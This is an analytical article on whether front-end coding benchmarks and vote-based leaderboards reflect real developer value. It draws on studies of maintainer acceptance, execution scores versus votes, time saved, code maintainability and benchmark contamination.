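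A score can also leave unclear which technologies were tested. Willison noted in *WebDev Arena* that the early Arena leaderboard was in effect a test of React, TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with type checks) and Tailwind. A Vue developer would have learned little from it about how well models write Vue. Arena now sorts requests into categories, which helps someone who mostly needs one kind of page.

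A vote between two pages also can't show whether a model gives every client the same design. *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, reports on Design Creativity Bench, which tests this. All 15 models met more than 90% of the criteria in each brief, and the best one beat the human reference. But the models' designs resembled one another more than they resembled human designs, and they varied less from brief to brief. Checklist scores above 90% do little to distinguish these models, although designers may still strongly prefer some over others. On Contra's briefs, the models' share of wins ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 90% for Gestalt.

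### Do execution scores agree with the votes?

Most of the published correlations involve scores for appearance. In 2025, the ranking in *ArtifactsBench*, which is based on code and screenshots, closely matched a ranking from public votes. Contra Labs reports a correlation of 0.94 between designers' ratings of the models and scores on a rubric with 35 dimensions. As with WebCompass's correlations, a figure this high is easier to get when the models vary widely in quality. A design rubric also doesn't test whether features such as a checkout work.

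*JoyFrontBench* does test that, and its five models can be compared with Arena's ratings from early September 2026:

| Model | Success in OpenHands | Success in OpenCode | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 57.62% | 56.67% | 1670 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.67% | 45.71% | 1674 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.71% | 46.67% | 1617 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.62% | 35.71% | 1580 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.00% | 49.05% | 1613 |

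(Two of the Arena ratings are less certain, because only the maker and the price identify the entries as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.)

With the OpenHands results, the two rankings differ by two swaps between neighbouring models, giving a ρ of 0.8. With only five models, even a random order would match Arena's at least this well about one time in 15. The OpenCode results for the same models give a ρ of 0.3, and ranking them by average task score in OpenHands gives 0.5. The agreement depends so much on the harness and the scoring rule that these data don't establish whether application success predicts votes.

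In early September, IT之家 reported that GLM 5.3 Flash had entered Arena's web development board, which ranks models by votes, in 15th place, ahead of more than a hundred other entries. In December the same model passed fewer than a fifth of the workflows in Vals AI's tests of complete applications. A model can apparently make pages that people like and still fail at most of what an application has to do. The votes and tests agree better on the top models. Vals AI's scores put Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol in the same order as Arena's votes did in November, though Arena's ratings for the last three are within 18 points of each other.

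### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Developers usually propose changes to a shared project in a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before merging it into the main code. Passing the tests is only part of what the maintainer looks for.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared benchmark results with maintainers' judgements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades bug fixes with automated tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each pull request or ask for changes. If they asked for changes, they said whether the main reason was that the fix didn't work, that it broke other code, or that the code was of poor quality.

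Maintainers are inconsistent too, and may reject good work, so METR also had them judge pull requests written by people and used the acceptance rate as a baseline. If they accepted 70% of the human work and 35% of a model's, the model's adjusted score would be 35 divided by 70, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. There was also weaker evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the scores. If that is correct, a ten-point rise on such a benchmark means a smaller rise in code that a project can use.

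The study may understate how much of this code would eventually be merged, because people usually revise their code when a reviewer requests changes, and a model could do so too. Tests can also reject code that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from pull requests are often too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

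Almost none of this evidence concerns front ends. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve Python projects, according to Epoch AI, and Python code normally runs on the server. The gap could be larger or smaller for web pages. A front-end reviewer has more reasons to reject a change, such as a button that ignores the company's style or a menu that a screen reader can't use. The closest front-end evidence comes from ProductWebBench, where more than a quarter of the completed changes failed some other check. A careful maintainer would presumably have sent many of those back. But the benchmark has no human reviewers, so it can't measure complaints about the code itself.

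### Does the work get done faster?

Time is what many developers and their employers care about most, and benchmark scores are only loosely connected with it. Suppose a developer asks a model to add a discount field to the shop. Writing the request, reading the code and trying the page take *a* minutes. The result is right with probability *p*, and otherwise the developer needs another *b* minutes to repair it. The expected time is

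*T* = *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*

With *a* = 50 and *b* = 60, raising *p* from 50% to 90% cuts the expected time from 80 minutes to 56. Raising it from 90% to 100% saves only six more minutes. Above 90%, a better model saves much more time only if the developer trusts it enough to check less, and a benchmark average isn't a good enough reason to check less on a page that takes payments. If the developer could do the whole job by hand in 45 minutes, using even a perfect model would take five minutes longer.

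Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) measures everyday work more closely than a vote does. It ranks 69 models on about 1.06 million sessions in which people gave agents their own tasks. It combines signs of whether the agent completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, how well the user could steer it, and how reliably it ran commands. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 held the first three places, in the same order as in Arena's web development votes. This is some evidence that the votes reflect more than looks, although the index covers every kind of coding and Arena runs both rankings.

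A single index score also hides how the models differ in task completion, time and cost. Fable led the index by 107 points, but on task completion alone the three models were within 12 points of each other and Sonnet was first. Fable took a median of one hour per task and cost a median of $33.11. Opus 5.5 took 26.4 minutes and cost $8.60 at its maximum setting, or 9.1 minutes and $4.71 at its high setting. Users may give the strongest model their largest jobs, so these medians may not compare equal work. The times also measure only how long the agent took, and a developer may or may not get other work done while waiting.

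Only an experiment can show how much time AI saves a person, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and they may choose different tasks. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized controlled experiment with Figma Make, a tool that turns written prompts into designs. It compares the time saved by designers and non-designers, and also examines design quality and how easy people found the task. Product design is close to front-end work but differs from changing the code of an existing site. A trial of one tool also can't show whether a tool with a higher benchmark score would save more time. Testing that would require people to do comparable work with several models whose scores are known.

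### Is the code easy to change later?

Suppose the shop sells twelve mugs. A model could write the product list in React in either of these ways:

```jsx
// Version 1: the same markup for each mug
<li><h3>Blue mug</h3><p>$8</p><button>Add one</button></li>
<li><h3>Red mug</h3><p>$8</p><button>Add one</button></li>
// ...and ten more

// Version 2: one component, used for every mug
{mugs.map((mug) => (
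  <Product key={mug.id} name={mug.name} price={mug.price} />
))}
```

Both versions can look and behave the same in a browser, so a test that only runs the page gives them the same score. But if the shop wants a "Sold out" label, a developer has to add it in twelve places in the first version and only once, in the `Product` component, in the second. If each edit has a 2% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in twelve edits is about 21%.

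In DesignBench, models from 2025 usually wrote the first kind of code, but they only had to copy a picture, so they had little reason to plan for later changes.

Duplication matters somewhat less when a model also makes the later changes, since it can rewrite twelve list items in seconds. But models had difficulty extending their own applications in ViBench and EvoWeb, which suggests that duplication still causes them problems. These tests come closest to measuring maintainability by running the code, because poor structure eventually leads to faults that a browser can reveal. However, nine follow-up requests are few compared with years of changes to a real product, and neither test includes a human developer who has to understand the code.

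A model judge can also read the code and rate its quality, as in LiveEvalBench. Such a rating predicts maintainability only if highly rated code is quicker or safer to change later. A benchmark could easily test this by having models build the same application, having the judge rate each version, and then giving every version to the same developer or agent with the same list of changes.

### How benchmark tasks differ from a developer's work

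Most benchmark tasks are self-contained. Even in *JoyFrontBench*, which started from practitioners' needs, the problems leave out the company's own services, and models invent their own data. This makes the tests fair and repeatable, but it also removes incomplete server data, a common source of bugs. For example, the shop's server might return a mug without a price. If the price is `null`, JavaScript calculates `qty * null` as 0, and the customer sees a total of $0. If the field is missing, the page shows "$NaN". A model that writes its own list of mugs will rarely leave out a price, so the test is unlikely to expose either fault. A benchmark could cover such cases with little extra work by loading a prepared set of awkward data after the model has finished.

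Real front ends usually have existing code and often a design system, which is a company's shared collection of components, colours and spacing rules. A developer who needs a button there should use the company's `Button`. A model that writes a new one may produce a page that works and looks attractive but is wrong for the project, because later changes to the company's buttons won't reach it. Tasks that start from an empty folder can't test this. ProductWebBench and SWE-bench Multimodal start from existing repositories, so their scores should in principle better reflect work in a team. But they also reward passing checks, and METR's study shows that a maintainer can still find a lot to criticise in code that passes.

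Another problem with public tasks is contamination. If a benchmark's requests, tests or reference solutions are in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Epoch AI mentions this risk for SWE-bench Verified, whose bug fixes come from well-known public projects. The risk also applies to front-end benchmarks that have been public for more than a year, such as WebGen-Bench. WebGen-Bench scores have risen greatly since May 2025. Most of that rise is probably real improvement, since scores on other benchmarks have risen a lot too, but the scores alone don't show how much came from familiarity with the requests.

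Keeping some tasks private helps limit and detect contamination. *JoyFrontBench* draws its private test problems and its public ones from different scenarios, so seeing the public set doesn't reveal the test set. The average success rate was about 51% on both. This is little evidence about contamination so far, because the public problems were new when the models attempted them, but it provides a baseline for later models. If a later model scored 15 points higher on the public set, contamination would be an obvious possible cause.

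Leaderboards that use fresh requests from visitors are harder to memorise, but companies can still train their models to win votes. Design Arena makes this easier because, according to Sacra, it sells data to the companies it ranks. Learning what people like is a legitimate aim, but it can raise a model's rating without improving the parts of its work that voters never check.

### Linking a score to developers' time

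None of the front-end benchmarks discussed so far measures developers' time or output, so their scores alone can't show whether a higher-scoring model saves developers time. To test this, researchers could choose several models with widely spaced scores and have developers use them on ordinary tasks in their own front-end projects. For each task, the researchers would randomly assign the developer one of the models or no AI, without revealing the model's name. They would measure the time until a colleague merges the change, then return after three months to count the bugs and the code that had been rewritten.

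Such a trial would be large because task lengths vary. If about two thirds of tasks took between half and twice the median time, reliably detecting a 15% difference between two models would require about 290 tasks with each. Testing five models would require 1,450 tasks and still give only five points on a graph of score against time.

A cheaper study could compare individual applications instead of models. Researchers could take 200 applications that models have already built for a benchmark, hide their scores, and time developers as they get each one to a state a client would accept. With a score and a time for each application, they could estimate the correlation to within plus or minus about 0.14. If an application that scores 90% took almost as long to finish as one that scores 70%, the extra points would be coming from parts of the job that developers find easy to fix.
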